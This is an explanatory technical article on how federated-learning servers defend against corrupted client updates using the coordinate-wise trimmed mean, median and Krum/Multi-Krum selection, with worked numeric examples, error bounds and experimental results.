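# Trimmed mean and top-k selection of client updates in federated learning with corrupted clients

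## Federated averaging and the corruption bound

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays spread over many devices or institutions. The usual example is phones that hold photos and typed messages, and another is hospitals that cannot pool their patients' records. Each participant, or client, trains the shared model on its own data and sends a central server only its update, which is the resulting change in the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The server combines the updates into a new shared model, and the cycle repeats.

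The standard way to combine client updates is to average them, but a single bad value can shift an average by any amount. Bad updates come from failing hardware, mislabelled data, or an attacker who controls some of the clients. Trimming and top-k selection are two families of rules that replace the plain average. Trimming discards extreme values and averages the rest. Top-k selection ranks the updates by how credible they look and averages the best k. Both require an upper limit on the number of bad clients, set in advance, and their guarantees hold only if the true number does not exceed it.

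### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues gave federated learning its name and its standard algorithm, federated averaging, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). A round runs as follows:

1. The server picks a random subset of the clients and sends them the current parameters, w.
2. Each chosen client trains on its own data by stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the model's error on the batch rises fastest), moves the parameters a short step the opposite way and goes on to the next batch, often for several passes over the data.
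3. Client i returns its update uᵢ, the trained parameters minus w.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the result to w.

The original algorithm gives a client with twice as many examples twice the weight in the average. Most studies of corrupted clients use equal weights instead, including Li, Ngai and Voigt's *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023), which compares eight combining rules under five attacks. With n clients and equal weights, the new model is w + (u₁ + … + uₙ)/n.

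The repeated local passes reduce communication, which suits phones because their upload links are slow and their processors are mostly idle. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with one gradient step per round. When a client takes only one step, its update is the gradient times a fixed factor, and many theorems about corrupted clients cover only this case.

McMahan and colleagues mentioned the problem of corrupted client updates but set it aside. In an example with ten clients and a one-parameter model, eight honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0. The other two send 100 each. The ten values sum to 208, so the plain mean is 20.8, and the server takes a step about twenty times too long. The two corrupted clients could do more damage with less conspicuous values. If each sends −9, the sum is −10 and the mean is −1, which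 exactly reverses the honest step.

A single corrupted client can make the mean of n values equal any target T by sending nT minus the sum of the other values. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the same for vectors and for every weighted sum with non-zero weights, so reweighting the clients does not help. The server could cancel the bad update by giving it zero weight, but it would have to know which update was bad.

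### Corrupted clients

A corrupted client is one whose update may be any vector at all. Such clients are called "Byzantine", after a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan while some of them are traitors. The definition covers both crashed phones and deliberate attacks. Theorists usually assume an attack, and a rule that withstands the attackers described below also withstands accidental faults. Blanchard and colleagues let the attacker see every honest update and the server's rule before choosing what to send, and let corrupted clients coordinate. In *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017), the attacker also has all the training data and the server's random bits, and its only limit is that it cannot alter the data stored on the machines. In the failure model of *Zeno* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta,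 2018), the set of corrupted clients may change from round to round.

Many real problems are milder, in that a client can run the training program correctly on corrupted data. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an organisation training a spam filter on its users' mail, where a few users mark spam as legitimate. Label flipping is a common way to simulate this in experiments. With ten classes numbered 0 to 9, the corrupted client relabels every example of class l as 9 − l and then trains as usual.

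The distinction matters because honest computation limits the damage that poisoned labels can do. Peng and colleagues assume that the gradient of a client with poisoned labels stays within a fixed distance of the honest average, a limit that does not apply to corrupted updates. They prove that the assumption holds for softmax regression, a simple classifier, and observe that it holds in neural networks. Under this assumption, and when the honest clients' data differ enough from one another, they prove that the plain mean has a smaller error bound than the robust rules they compare it with. Someone worried only about mislabelled data may therefore do better without trimming.

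Corrupted data are a milder threat than crafted gradients as long as something restricts the data a client can submit. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, study personalised federated learning, in which every client keeps its own model and a penalty ties it to the shared one. They prove that if a client can steer the shared model to a target by sending crafted gradients that converge, it can get arbitrarily close to the same target by submitting a crafted dataset. The proof requires convex losses, which deep networks do not have, and a system that learns any client's preferred model once that client supplies enough data. Their attacker can also invent whole datasets of any size, whereas Peng and colleagues' attacker can change only labels. There is little to restrict the data clients submit on a platform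 where anyone can open fake accounts and fill them with activity.

### The bound b and the limit of one half

Let f be the actual number of corrupted clients and b the number that the rule is set to withstand. In the ten-client example, f is 2, and a cautious operator might set b to 2 or 3. The value of b determines how many values a trimming rule drops from each end and how many updates a selection rule keeps, usually k = n − b.

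The parameter b is separate from f because nobody can count f from the updates. A corrupted client can train on a forged but legitimate-looking objective and follow every instruction, so *Scalable Distributed Optimization of Multi-Dimensional Functions Despite Byzantine Adversaries* (2024) concludes that the parameter can only be the maximum number of corrupted clients to tolerate. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* takes f as known, arguing that the operator can estimate it from failure statistics. That is reasonable for machines that crash at a steady rate, but much less so for an attacker who has not attacked before. Experiments often avoid the question by setting b = f. *FLTrust* (2020), which proposes a different kind of rule, does this for the competing rules and notes that it favours them.

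Setting b too low is more dangerous than setting it too high. With b = 1 in the example, trimming one value from each end leaves a 100 in the average. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) prove in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* that a rule built for b corrupted clients can have unbounded error when f exceeds b, and that a larger b reduces accuracy.

If the server has only the updates to go on, no choice of b helps once half the clients are corrupted. Suppose five clients send 1 and five send 100, and either group could be the honest one. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so any fixed rule returns the same answer, and an answer close to 1 is badly wrong if the honest clients sent 100. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021) use this argument in a proof in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*. They take two clients,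 each with an error function that has a single lowest point, and require the rule to land within some distance ε of the honest client's lowest point. The corrupted client behaves exactly like an honest one whose lowest point is slightly more than 2ε away. The two acceptable regions then do not overlap, so no output can lie in both, however large ε is. A randomized rule also fails, because for at least one choice of honest client it is right no more than half the time.

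The limit applies to the updates that go into each average, so random sampling of clients can break it. If 20 of 100 clients are corrupted and the server draws ten at random each round, three or more of the ten are corrupted in about 32% of rounds, which exceeds b = 2. At least half the sample is corrupted in about 2.5% of rounds, or about 25 rounds in every 1,000. For this reason, Li and colleagues had every client take part in every round. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) raises the same point about clients that come and go, but adds that a bad round need not ruin the model, since the result also depends on what the corrupted clients send.

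When the server weights clients by their data, the honest clients must hold more than half the total weight, and outnumbering the corrupted ones is not enough. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) examines a medical dataset divided among six centres, one of which holds 53.4% of the training examples. A median weighted by data always equals that centre's update, even when no centre is corrupted. If that centre is corrupted, the server adopts its update entirely, although the other five are honest.

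Trusted data remove this limit because a server with a few examples of its own can try both candidate steps, 1 and 100, and see which one reduces the error. Xie and colleagues score updates this way and need only one honest client. *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov, 2026) weights updates by their agreement with a gradient computed on trusted data. Its convergence theorem also holds with a single honest client, though training slows as the honest share shrinks. *FLTrust* uses only 100 trusted examples by default.

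The server then depends on those examples. The error bound of Shestakov and colleagues contains a term for the mismatch between the trusted data and the honest clients' data, and further training does not remove it. Representative examples may also be hard to get, because federated learning was chosen to keep the data private. *SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by having clients supply the test examples under encryption, but some of those clients may be corrupted too, so the method again requires an honest majority.

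### Clients with different data

So far we have assumed that honest clients are nearly alike, which is why their values in the example lay between 0.8 and 1.2. This is the i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") case, in which each client's examples are drawn at random from one common pool and its gradient is the common gradient plus some noise. Real clients' data are seldom i.i.d. One person photographs dogs and another photographs food, so their honest updates point in different directions. Non-i.i.d. data make the server's task harder because an honest client with unusual examples can look like a corrupted one.

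Most researchers simulate such differences with the Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of proportions that add up to one. In *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019) split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes, among 100 clients with 500 images each. They drew a random mix of the ten classes for every client. A parameter, here a, controls how uneven the mixes are. The clients' mixes become identical as a grows very large, and each client holds only one class as a approaches zero. With five clients per round, one local pass and no corrupted clients, the accuracy of federated averaging fell to around 35% on very uneven splits, against 86% for a model trained on all the data in one place.

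Values of a are hard to compare between papers. Hsu and colleagues multiply a by class proportions that sum to one, so with ten equally common classes each class gets a/10. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) gives each class the full a, and describes a = 0.5 as severe. With ten balanced classes, the chance that two random examples from the same client share a class is 10% for i.i.d. data. At a = 0.5, it is 25% under the 2026 paper's convention and 70% under Hsu and colleagues' convention. *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023) divides each class among the clients instead of drawing a class mix for each client, so clients also end up with different amounts of data.

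### What there is to trim

A server holding n updates can arrange them in a table with a row for each client and a column for each parameter. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean, defined in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018), drops the b largest and b smallest values in each column and averages the rest. With b = 2, it reduces the average in the ten-client example from 20.8 to 1.05. Because it trims each column separately, it may drop different clients' values for different parameters.

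Selection keeps or discards whole rows, each of which is one client's update. It needs a score for each update, with a higher score meaning the update looks more credible. The score may depend on how close the update lies to the others or how much it improves the model on test examples. Krum, the rule of Blanchard and colleagues, uses a sum of squared distances in which smaller is better, so the score is the negative of that sum. The server averages the k updates with the highest scores. Krum in its basic form keeps only one.

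A server can also trim the scores, which is easy to confuse with trimming the updates. In the system of Choi and colleagues, several clients' data yield separate scores for the same update. If b is 2, each update gets five scores; the server drops the highest and the lowest, one of which may have come from a corrupted client, and averages the other three. This step leaves the update's parameter values unchanged. The system then ranks the updates by their averaged scores and keeps the best n − b whole.

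With ten clients and b = 2, the coordinate-wise trimmed mean averages six values for each parameter, while top-k selection averages eight complete updates. The difference matters when a corrupted client sends ordinary values for almost every parameter and an extreme value for one. Trimming drops the extreme value and can keep the rest. Selection must keep or drop the whole update, and if it keeps the update, the extreme value enters the average with a weight of one eighth.

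## Trimming the extreme values of each parameter

For one of the model's d parameters, let v(1) ≤ v(2) ≤ … ≤ v(n) be the clients' values in increasing order. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean ("coordinate" is the statisticians' word for one entry in the list of parameters) is the average of the n − 2b values in the middle:

(v(b+1) + v(b+2) + … + v(n−b)) / (n − 2b)

The bound b must be below n/2, because otherwise no value would remain. If several clients send the same value, it makes no difference which of them the server drops.

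### The procedure and its cost

In each round the server works as follows:

1. It collects the n updates, each a list of d numbers.
2. For parameter j, it takes the jth number from every update and sorts these n values.
3. It deletes the b smallest and the b largest.
4. It averages the rest and writes the result into position j of the combined update.
5. After doing this for all d parameters, it adds the combined update to the model.

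In the ten-client example the sorted values are 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 100 and 100. With b = 2, the server drops 0.8, one 0.9 and both 100s. The other six add up to 6.3, so the result is 1.05, compared with a mean of 1.0 for the eight honest clients. If the corrupted clients each send −9 instead, the result is 0.95. Raising one input never lowers a trimmed mean, so the result stays between 0.95 and 1.05 whatever the two clients send.

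Sorting n numbers takes on the order of n log n operations, so a full round takes d·n·log n. However, the server only needs the values in the two tails. *Phocas* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) uses a selection algorithm, which finds the kth smallest of n numbers in time proportional to n. The paper reports a total close to d·n when b is large, the same order as plain averaging. Krum compares every pair of updates, which takes d·n². With 100 clients and ignoring constants, Krum takes 10,000 operations per parameter and a full sort takes about 660.

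*Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) proposes a system for banks and hospitals that uses the trimmed mean by default, partly because it takes little computation. Another reason is that the system adds random noise to hide individual records, and this noise disturbs Krum's ranking of near neighbours more than it disturbs an average of middle values.

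Many implementations take the trimming fraction β instead of b and round β·n down to a whole number. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) uses four clients and β = 0.25, so the server removes one value at each end and keeps two. With β = 0.2, β·n is 0.8, which rounds down to zero, and the server computes a plain mean without any warning. An operator with few clients should therefore calculate b first.

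### How much influence a corrupted client keeps

Suppose that f ≤ b. If a corrupted value is larger than every honest value, then every value ranked above it is also corrupted. At most f values are corrupted, so it is among the f largest. The server deletes the b largest values, so it deletes this one. By the same reasoning, it deletes any corrupted value smaller than every honest value. Any surviving corrupted value therefore lies between the smallest and the largest honest value, and so does the average of the survivors. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) identifies this as the only fact about trimming that its analysis needs. The argument requires f ≤ b but assumes nothing about how large the corrupted values are or how the honest values are distributed.

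Corrupted clients can still influence the result in two ways. They can send values inside the honest range, which the server has no reason to drop. They can also send extreme values on one side, which the server deletes along with the same number of honest values from the other side. In the example, the two 100s cause the server to delete the honest values 0.8 and 0.9, which accounts for the extra 0.05 in the average.

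Yin and colleagues turned this into a bound. Let μ be the correct value of the parameter's update, t the distance between the honest average and μ, and s the largest distance between any single honest value and μ. The survivors are all the honest values, minus the honest values that the server deleted, plus the corrupted values that it kept. The server deletes at most 2b honest values, each within s of μ. It keeps at most b corrupted values, and each of these is also within s of μ because it lies between two honest values. The deviations of the survivors therefore add up to at most n·t + 3b·s. Dividing by the n − 2b survivors gives

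error ≤ (t + 3βs) / (1 − 2β).

In the example, with μ = 1.0, t is 0, s is 0.2 and β is 0.2, so the bound is 0.2. The worst actual error is 0.05, so the bound is loose here, but it holds for any attack and shows that the damage scales with the spread of the honest values.

That spread can be large compared with the step the model should take. Xie and colleagues trained a small neural network on handwritten digits with 20 clients, six of them corrupted. The corrupted clients sent the sum of all the honest gradients multiplied by −10²⁰, and the trimmed mean converged to a bad solution. With b = 6, the server would delete all six corrupted values for each parameter, along with the six honest values that point most strongly in the right direction, leaving the lowest eight of the 14 honest values. If the honest values follow a normal distribution, these eight average about 0.7 standard deviations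 below the true gradient. When the gradient is smaller than that, as often happens late in training, the model moves the wrong way.

Phocas, the rule that Xie and colleagues propose, addresses this by computing the trimmed mean and then averaging the n − b values closest to it. In the ten-client example, the trimmed mean is 1.05, the eight values closest to it are the honest ones, and their average is 1.0. Under the attack just described, Phocas performed as if no client were corrupted. The evidence favoring Phocas is experimental, because its theoretical guarantee is weaker than the trimmed mean's. For 20 clients and f = b = 6, Xie and colleagues can guarantee an expected squared error of at most about 22 times the variance of one honest gradient for Phocas and about 3 times for the trimmed mean.

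### The error after many rounds

A bound on one round does not show how good the final model is. Yin and colleagues analyzed the final model for n clients that each hold N i.i.d. examples. In every round, each honest client computes the gradient on all of its examples, and the server takes one step along the trimmed mean. The trimming fraction β must be at least f/n and at most 1/2 − ε for some ε > 0. The gradients must be sub-exponential, meaning that the probability of a large deviation falls at least exponentially with its size. Their main theorem also assumes that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is always at least some λ > 0, and that its curvature never exceeds some L.

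Under these conditions the distance between the model and the best possible parameters shrinks by at least a factor of 1 − λ/(L + λ) in every round, until it reaches a floor. The height of the floor is, up to constants, logarithms and a dependence on d,

β/√N + 1/√(N·n).

Both terms come from the one-round bound. An honest client's value is an average of N examples, so its typical distance from the truth is proportional to 1/√N. This distance is the spread s. The theorem requires light tails because they keep the largest of n such deviations close to the typical one. The bound multiplies s by 3β, which makes the error due to corruption proportional to β/√N. The average over all honest clients pools nearly N·n examples, so its error t is about 1/√(N·n), and this error would remain even if every client were honest.

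With 100 clients, 10,000 examples per client and b = 10, the corruption term is 0.1/100 = 0.001 and the sampling term is 1/√1,000,000, also 0.001. The two are equal whenever b = √n. *Communication-efficient Byzantine-robust distributed learning with statistical guarantee* (2021) shows more generally that protecting against corrupted clients does not increase the error's order of magnitude as long as the corrupted fraction is at most of order 1/√n. With 10,000 clients, 1/√n is only 1%. Adding clients lowers only the sampling term if the share of corrupted clients stays the same, while adding data per client lowers both terms.

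Yin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on this sum in its dependence on f/n, N and n. Their proof uses the simplest learning problem, estimating the mean of a normal distribution, and resembles the argument for the limit of one half. Suppose a tenth of the clients are corrupted and the true mean is one of two numbers 0.28 standard deviations apart, where the standard deviation is that of one client's average. The distributions of honest averages around the two numbers overlap so much that corrupted clients can fill in the difference, and the server receives the same data in both cases. Its estimate is therefore off by at least 0.14 standard deviations in one of them. The gap that the attackers can hide grows roughly in proportion to f/n, and the standard deviation shrinks as 1/√N, so the unavoidable error is of order (f/n)/√N. The trimmed mean's error is of this order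 if b is at most a constant multiple of f.

For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, Yin and colleagues obtain the same rate for the gap in loss. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, they prove only that training reaches a point where the gradient is about as small as the floor. That point may be a saddle, which is a minimum in some directions and a maximum in others. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) shows that corrupted clients can create a false minimum near a saddle even when the server uses a robust rule. The paper's remedy is to push the model in random directions several times, far enough to overcome the attack, and check whether it then moves away.

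Like many in this field, these theorems cover only clients that take one step per round, and they do not extend to non-i.i.d. data.

### The dependence on the number of parameters

The full bound of Yin and colleagues carries a factor of d, the number of parameters. For a model with a million parameters, this makes the guarantee too weak to be useful unless the clients hold enormous amounts of data. One factor of √d arises because corrupted clients that can shift each parameter by a small amount δ can shift all of them at once, for a total displacement of δ√d. The other comes from the proof. The clients reuse the same data in every round, so corrupted clients could steer the model towards parameter values at which the honest data happen to be misleading. To rule this out, the proof requires the bound to hold at every possible parameter value simultaneously, which adds the second √d.

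In the saddle-point paper, Yin and colleagues set out the floors with d included:

| Rule | Corruption term | Sampling term | Further term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | (f/n)·d/√N | d/√(N·n) | none |
| Median of each parameter | (f/n)·√d/√N | d/√(N·n) | √d/N |
| Iterative filtering | √(f/n)/√N | √d/√(N·n) | none |
| Lower limit for any algorithm | (f/n)/√N | √d/√(N·n) | none |

Iterative filtering examines whole gradients, finds the direction in which they vary suspiciously much, and removes the outliers along it. The corruption term in its bound does not grow with d, but it contains √(f/n), which is larger than f/n. If 1% of clients are corrupted, √(f/n) is 0.1, and the trimmed mean's (f/n)·d exceeds that once the model has more than ten parameters. Ignoring constants, the trimmed mean therefore has the worse bound for nearly every model of practical interest.

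Part of the gap comes from trimming each parameter separately, so a better proof would not remove it. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), if one assumes only that the gradients' variance in every direction is at most σ², any rule that takes the median or trimmed mean of each parameter must have an error of order σ√(d·f/n). The paper's own estimators achieve σ√(f/n). With a million parameters and 1% corruption, these are 100σ and 0.1σ, ignoring constants. Yin and colleagues assume light-tailed gradients, which improves the dependence on f/n but does not remove the factor of √d.

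The trimmed mean does better when measured by the robustness coefficient κ, which is a rule's worst-case squared error divided by the variance of the honest updates. Its κ contains no factor of d, and *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) proves parameter by parameter that it is optimal up to a constant. The two results are consistent because the variance is summed over all d parameters and so grows with d.

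### The coordinate-wise median

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter, or the average of the two middle values if n is even. In the ten-client example the middle values are 1.0 and 1.1, so the median is 1.05, the same as the trimmed mean with b = 2. The median is the trimmed mean with the largest possible b, which is 4 for ten clients. It therefore needs no estimate of f and tolerates any number of corrupted clients below half.

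The median uses little of what the honest clients send. For normally distributed values, the median of many clients has a variance about 57% higher than that of the mean, so the server would need about 57% more clients for the same precision. *FedSECA* (2024) prefers the trimmed mean because more clients contribute to each parameter.

The median also has a bias that extra clients do not remove, because every client's average is skewed in the same direction. When a distribution is skewed, its median differs from its mean. The exponential distribution, for example, has mean 1 and median 0.69. Averaging N examples on each client makes the distribution of client values more symmetrical, but for this distribution the median of the averages is still below 1 by about 1/(3N), or about 3% with ten examples per client. This bias causes the extra term of order 1/N in the median's error. Yin and colleagues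 conclude that the median matches the best possible rate only if each client has at least about as many examples as there are clients.

Two ways of dividing a million examples show when this matters (constants and d left out):

| Term | 100 clients with 10,000 examples each, b = 10 | 10,000 clients with 100 examples each, b = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption, β/√N | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Sampling, 1/√(N·n) | 0.001 | 0.001 |
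| Median only, 1/N | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The difference would not be noticeable with a hundred hospitals, but with ten thousand phones the median's bias is ten times larger than either of the other errors.

In return, the median's guarantee needs weaker assumptions about the gradients. Yin and colleagues assume only bounded variance and bounded skewness (a measure of lopsidedness), which rules out far fewer distributions than assuming light tails. But their theorem for the median also requires the corrupted fraction plus a quantity of order √(d/n) to stay below one half, so the number of clients n must be several times the number of parameters d. No federated training of a neural network involves nearly that many clients. The theorem for the trimmed mean has no such condition, but its factor of d makes the guarantee equally weak for large models.

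### The MNIST tests of 2018

Yin and colleagues tested both rules on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, which they divided at random into equal parts. The corrupted machines trained on wrong labels but otherwise followed the procedure, so their gradients had ordinary sizes. Two tests used label flipping, one with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and the other with a convolutional neural network. In the network test, each machine used a random 10% of its data in each step. In a third test, every machine trained a model to completion on its own data, with random labels on the corrupted machine, and the server combined the finished models once. The table gives the accuracy on test images in per cent.

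| Test | Machines | Corrupted | Mean, none corrupted | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 40 | 2 | 88.0 | 76.8 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| Convolutional network | 10 | 1 | 94.3 | 77.3 | 87.4 | 90.7 |
| Logistic regression, one round | 10 | 1 | 91.8 | 83.7 | 89.0 | not tested |

When two of 40 machines had mislabelled data, the plain mean lost eleven points, and the trimmed mean and the median each recovered nearly all of them. With ten machines in total, both rules recovered only part of the loss, and the trimmed mean beat the median by 3.3 points. The trimmed mean averaged eight of the ten values for each parameter while the median used two, which probably explains much of the gap. These results are consistent with Peng and colleagues' finding that the plain mean can beat robust rules under label poisoning, because that finding applies when honest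 clients hold sufficiently different data, and the data here were i.i.d.

Even the uncorrupted network in these early tests was far from fully trained, since convolutional networks routinely exceed 99% on MNIST. Yin and colleagues also set b equal to f and tried only poisoned labels. Later evaluations are harsher. *ByzFL* (2025), a software library for comparing such rules, runs each rule against a set of attacks and records the worst result. With ten honest clients, the trimmed mean did well under one of three attacks and badly under the other two, even though clipping and another protective step were applied before trimming.

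### Combined updates that match no client

The proof that any corrupted values left after trimming lie within the range of the honest values treats each parameter separately, so it still holds if different clients are corrupted for different parameters, as long as no parameter has more than b bad values. Xie and colleagues tested this with bit flips like those caused by unreliable transmission. For each of the first 1,000 parameters, they flipped bits in one of the 20 clients' values, so that every client's gradient was partly wrong. The trimmed mean and Phocas withstood this, but Krum did not, because it has to select a whole gradient and none was clean.

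Because the server trims each parameter separately, the combined update can be one that no client sent or would have sent. Suppose b = 1 and three honest clients send the updates (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) for a model with three parameters. For each parameter, the server receives two 1s and a 0, drops one of each and keeps the remaining 1, so the result is (1, 1, 1). Every client would have left one parameter unchanged, but the server changes all three. The plain mean would be ⅔ for every parameter. In a neural network, the effect of changing one parameter depends on the others, so a change that helps when a second parameter stays fixed may hurt when both change.

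Trimming keeps each parameter of the result between the smallest and largest honest values, so the result lies inside a box. A stricter requirement would be that the result is a weighted average of the honest updates, which means that it lies in their convex hull. In the example, (1, 1, 1) is in the box but not in the hull. Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues (2026) compared the two requirements in *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, using the smallest ball that contains all honest updates. A point in the hull is always inside this ball. For a point in the box, they could guarantee only that its distance from the centre is at most √d times the ball's radius, which is a factor of a thousand for a million parameters.

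Requiring the aggregate to lie in the convex hull of the honest clients' updates is impractical, because a server can guarantee this only if fewer than n/(d + 1) clients are corrupted, where n is the number of clients and d is the number of parameters. Protecting a million-parameter model against one corrupted client would take more than a million clients.

Even when the server can keep the combined update inside the box, meaning within the range of honest values for each parameter, the result can be far from the honest average. *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) describes a construction that shows this. With ten clients and b = 2, the eight honest clients form four pairs. The first pair sends 1 for the first parameter and 0 for the others, the second pair sends 1 for the second parameter only, and so on. The two corrupted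 clients send only zeros. The honest average is 0.25 for each of the four parameters, but the server sees two 1s and eight 0s for each, and trimming removes both 1s. The combined update is zero, so the model does not change, although every honest client sent a change. Any rule that guarantees a result inside the box must also return zero here, because the server cannot tell which two clients are corrupted. If they were the first pair, all the honest values for the first parameter would be 0, and the same reasoning applies to the other parameters.

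## Keeping the updates closest to the others

Trimming can produce a combined update outside the convex hull of the honest updates. Top-k selection avoids this if all k kept updates are honest, because their average lies inside the hull. The server scores the updates to try to rank honest ones ahead of corrupted ones. If it has no data of its own, it has to compute these scores from the n updates alone.

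### Scoring by length

The simplest score is the length of an update (its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The server drops the b longest updates and averages the other n − b. In the ten-client example with b = 2, it drops both 100s and gets 1.0, the mean of the honest updates. This takes hardly more computation than a plain average.

If f ≤ b, this rule never keeps a corrupted update that is longer than every honest one. If it did, the b dropped updates would be at least as long and therefore also corrupted, which would make b + 1 corrupted clients. The rule thus limits how far a corrupted update can push the model, but not in which direction. Sign flipping, one of the attacks that Li and colleagues tested, exploits this. In its simplest form, a corrupted client computes an honest gradient and sends its negative, which has the same length. The client does not need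 to know the other clients' updates.

Suppose the two corrupted clients in the example each send −1.0. The two longest updates are then 1.2 and one of the 1.1s, both honest. The server drops those and averages the other eight, including both reversed updates, to get 0.46. A plain mean of all ten would have given 0.6, so selecting by length makes the result worse here.

### Krum

Distances between updates take direction into account. Honest clients with similar data estimate the same gradient, so their updates lie close together, and a reversed update lies far from them. Blanchard and colleagues showed that choosing the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others withstands one corrupted client but not two, because two can cooperate. One sends a distant value and the other sends the mean of all the updates, which is the point with the smallest possible sum. In the example,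 if one sends 100 and the other sends 12, the ten values average 12, and the server chooses 12.

Krum, named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire, avoids this by ignoring the farthest updates. The server works as follows:

1. It computes the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update, it finds the n − b − 2 other updates nearest to it and adds up their squared distances.
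3. It ranks the updates by this sum, smallest first.
4. Krum returns the first update in the ranking and Multi-Krum averages the first k, so Krum is Multi-Krum with k = 1.

With ten clients and b = 2, each update's sum runs over its six nearest neighbours:

| Update | Clients sending it | Sum of squared distances |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 or 1.1 | 4 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 or 1.2 | 2 | 0.28 |
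| 100 | 2 | about 48,900 |

The two 100s are at distance zero from each other, but each needs five more neighbours, and those are honest values far away. Krum returns 1.0. Multi-Krum with k = 8 drops both 100s and averages the eight honest values, which also gives 1.0. The trimmed mean gave 1.05 because it also deleted two honest values, whereas Multi-Krum deletes only two updates in total, wherever they lie. In the sign-flipping example, Multi-Krum drops both reversed updates and again returns 1.0.

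A corrupted update can still be chosen, but only if its sum is no larger than that of any honest update. It then has to lie close to some honest updates, which limits the damage. Blanchard and colleagues used this to prove a guarantee for i.i.d. clients that send one gradient each. Krum's choice points, on average, less than 90 degrees away from the true gradient, as long as n > 2b + 2 and the true gradient is longer than η times the typical error of one honest client's gradient. The factor η depends on n and b. It is 6 for ten clients with b = 2, and about 21 for 100 clients with b = 10. The second condition fails near a minimum, where the gradient shrinks towards zero but the clients' errors do not. Larger batches reduce those errors, which postpones the failure.

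### Counting the neighbours

Papers differ on how many neighbours enter the sum. The original number, n − b − 2, leaves out b + 1 of the other updates. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2019) explains the one beyond b as a safety margin. At most b of the updates left out can be corrupted, so at least one is honest. Any corrupted update among an honest client's neighbours is then no farther away than that honest one, so attackers cannot inflate an honest client's sum beyond what the spread of the honest updates allows.

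*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) uses n − b − 1 neighbours, which raises the tolerance from b < (n − 2)/2 to b < n/2. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) uses n − b, which includes the update itself at distance zero and so leaves the same n − b − 1 others. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) counts the same way and describes the result as identical to the original, although the original uses one neighbour fewer. The federated-learning library Flower keeps the original number in its code (*Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum*).

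The ranking is the same either way in the ten-client example, but the difference matters when b is close to n/2. With five clients and b = 2, the original rule uses only one neighbour, so two corrupted clients that send the same vector each have a sum of zero and rank first. With two neighbours, each corrupted client's sum must also include its distance to an honest client.

### How many updates to keep

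Krum discards every client's update but one. If the honest updates are independent estimates of the same gradient, averaging k of them divides the variance by k, so with 100 clients and b = 10, Multi-Krum with k = 90 has about a tenth of Krum's standard deviation. According to El-Mhamdi and colleagues, when no client is corrupted, a rule that averages k updates progresses at k/n of the speed of plain averaging, so Krum with 100 clients can need 100 times as many steps.

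They tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with 11 clients, b = 2 and no corrupted clients. Multi-Krum averaged seven updates and came close to the accuracy of averaging all 11. The coordinate-wise median, which uses about one value per parameter, was clearly less accurate. Bareilles and colleagues report that practitioners generally prefer Multi-Krum to Krum.

Blanchard and colleagues first proposed to keep several updates by running Krum repeatedly, setting aside the selected update each time. This multiplies the computation by k and works only while enough updates remain. In the ten-client example with b = 2, the sixth update selected is a 100, because only five updates are left by then, each has a single neighbour, and the two 100s are at distance zero from each other. The paper's guarantee covers only the first three selections in this example.

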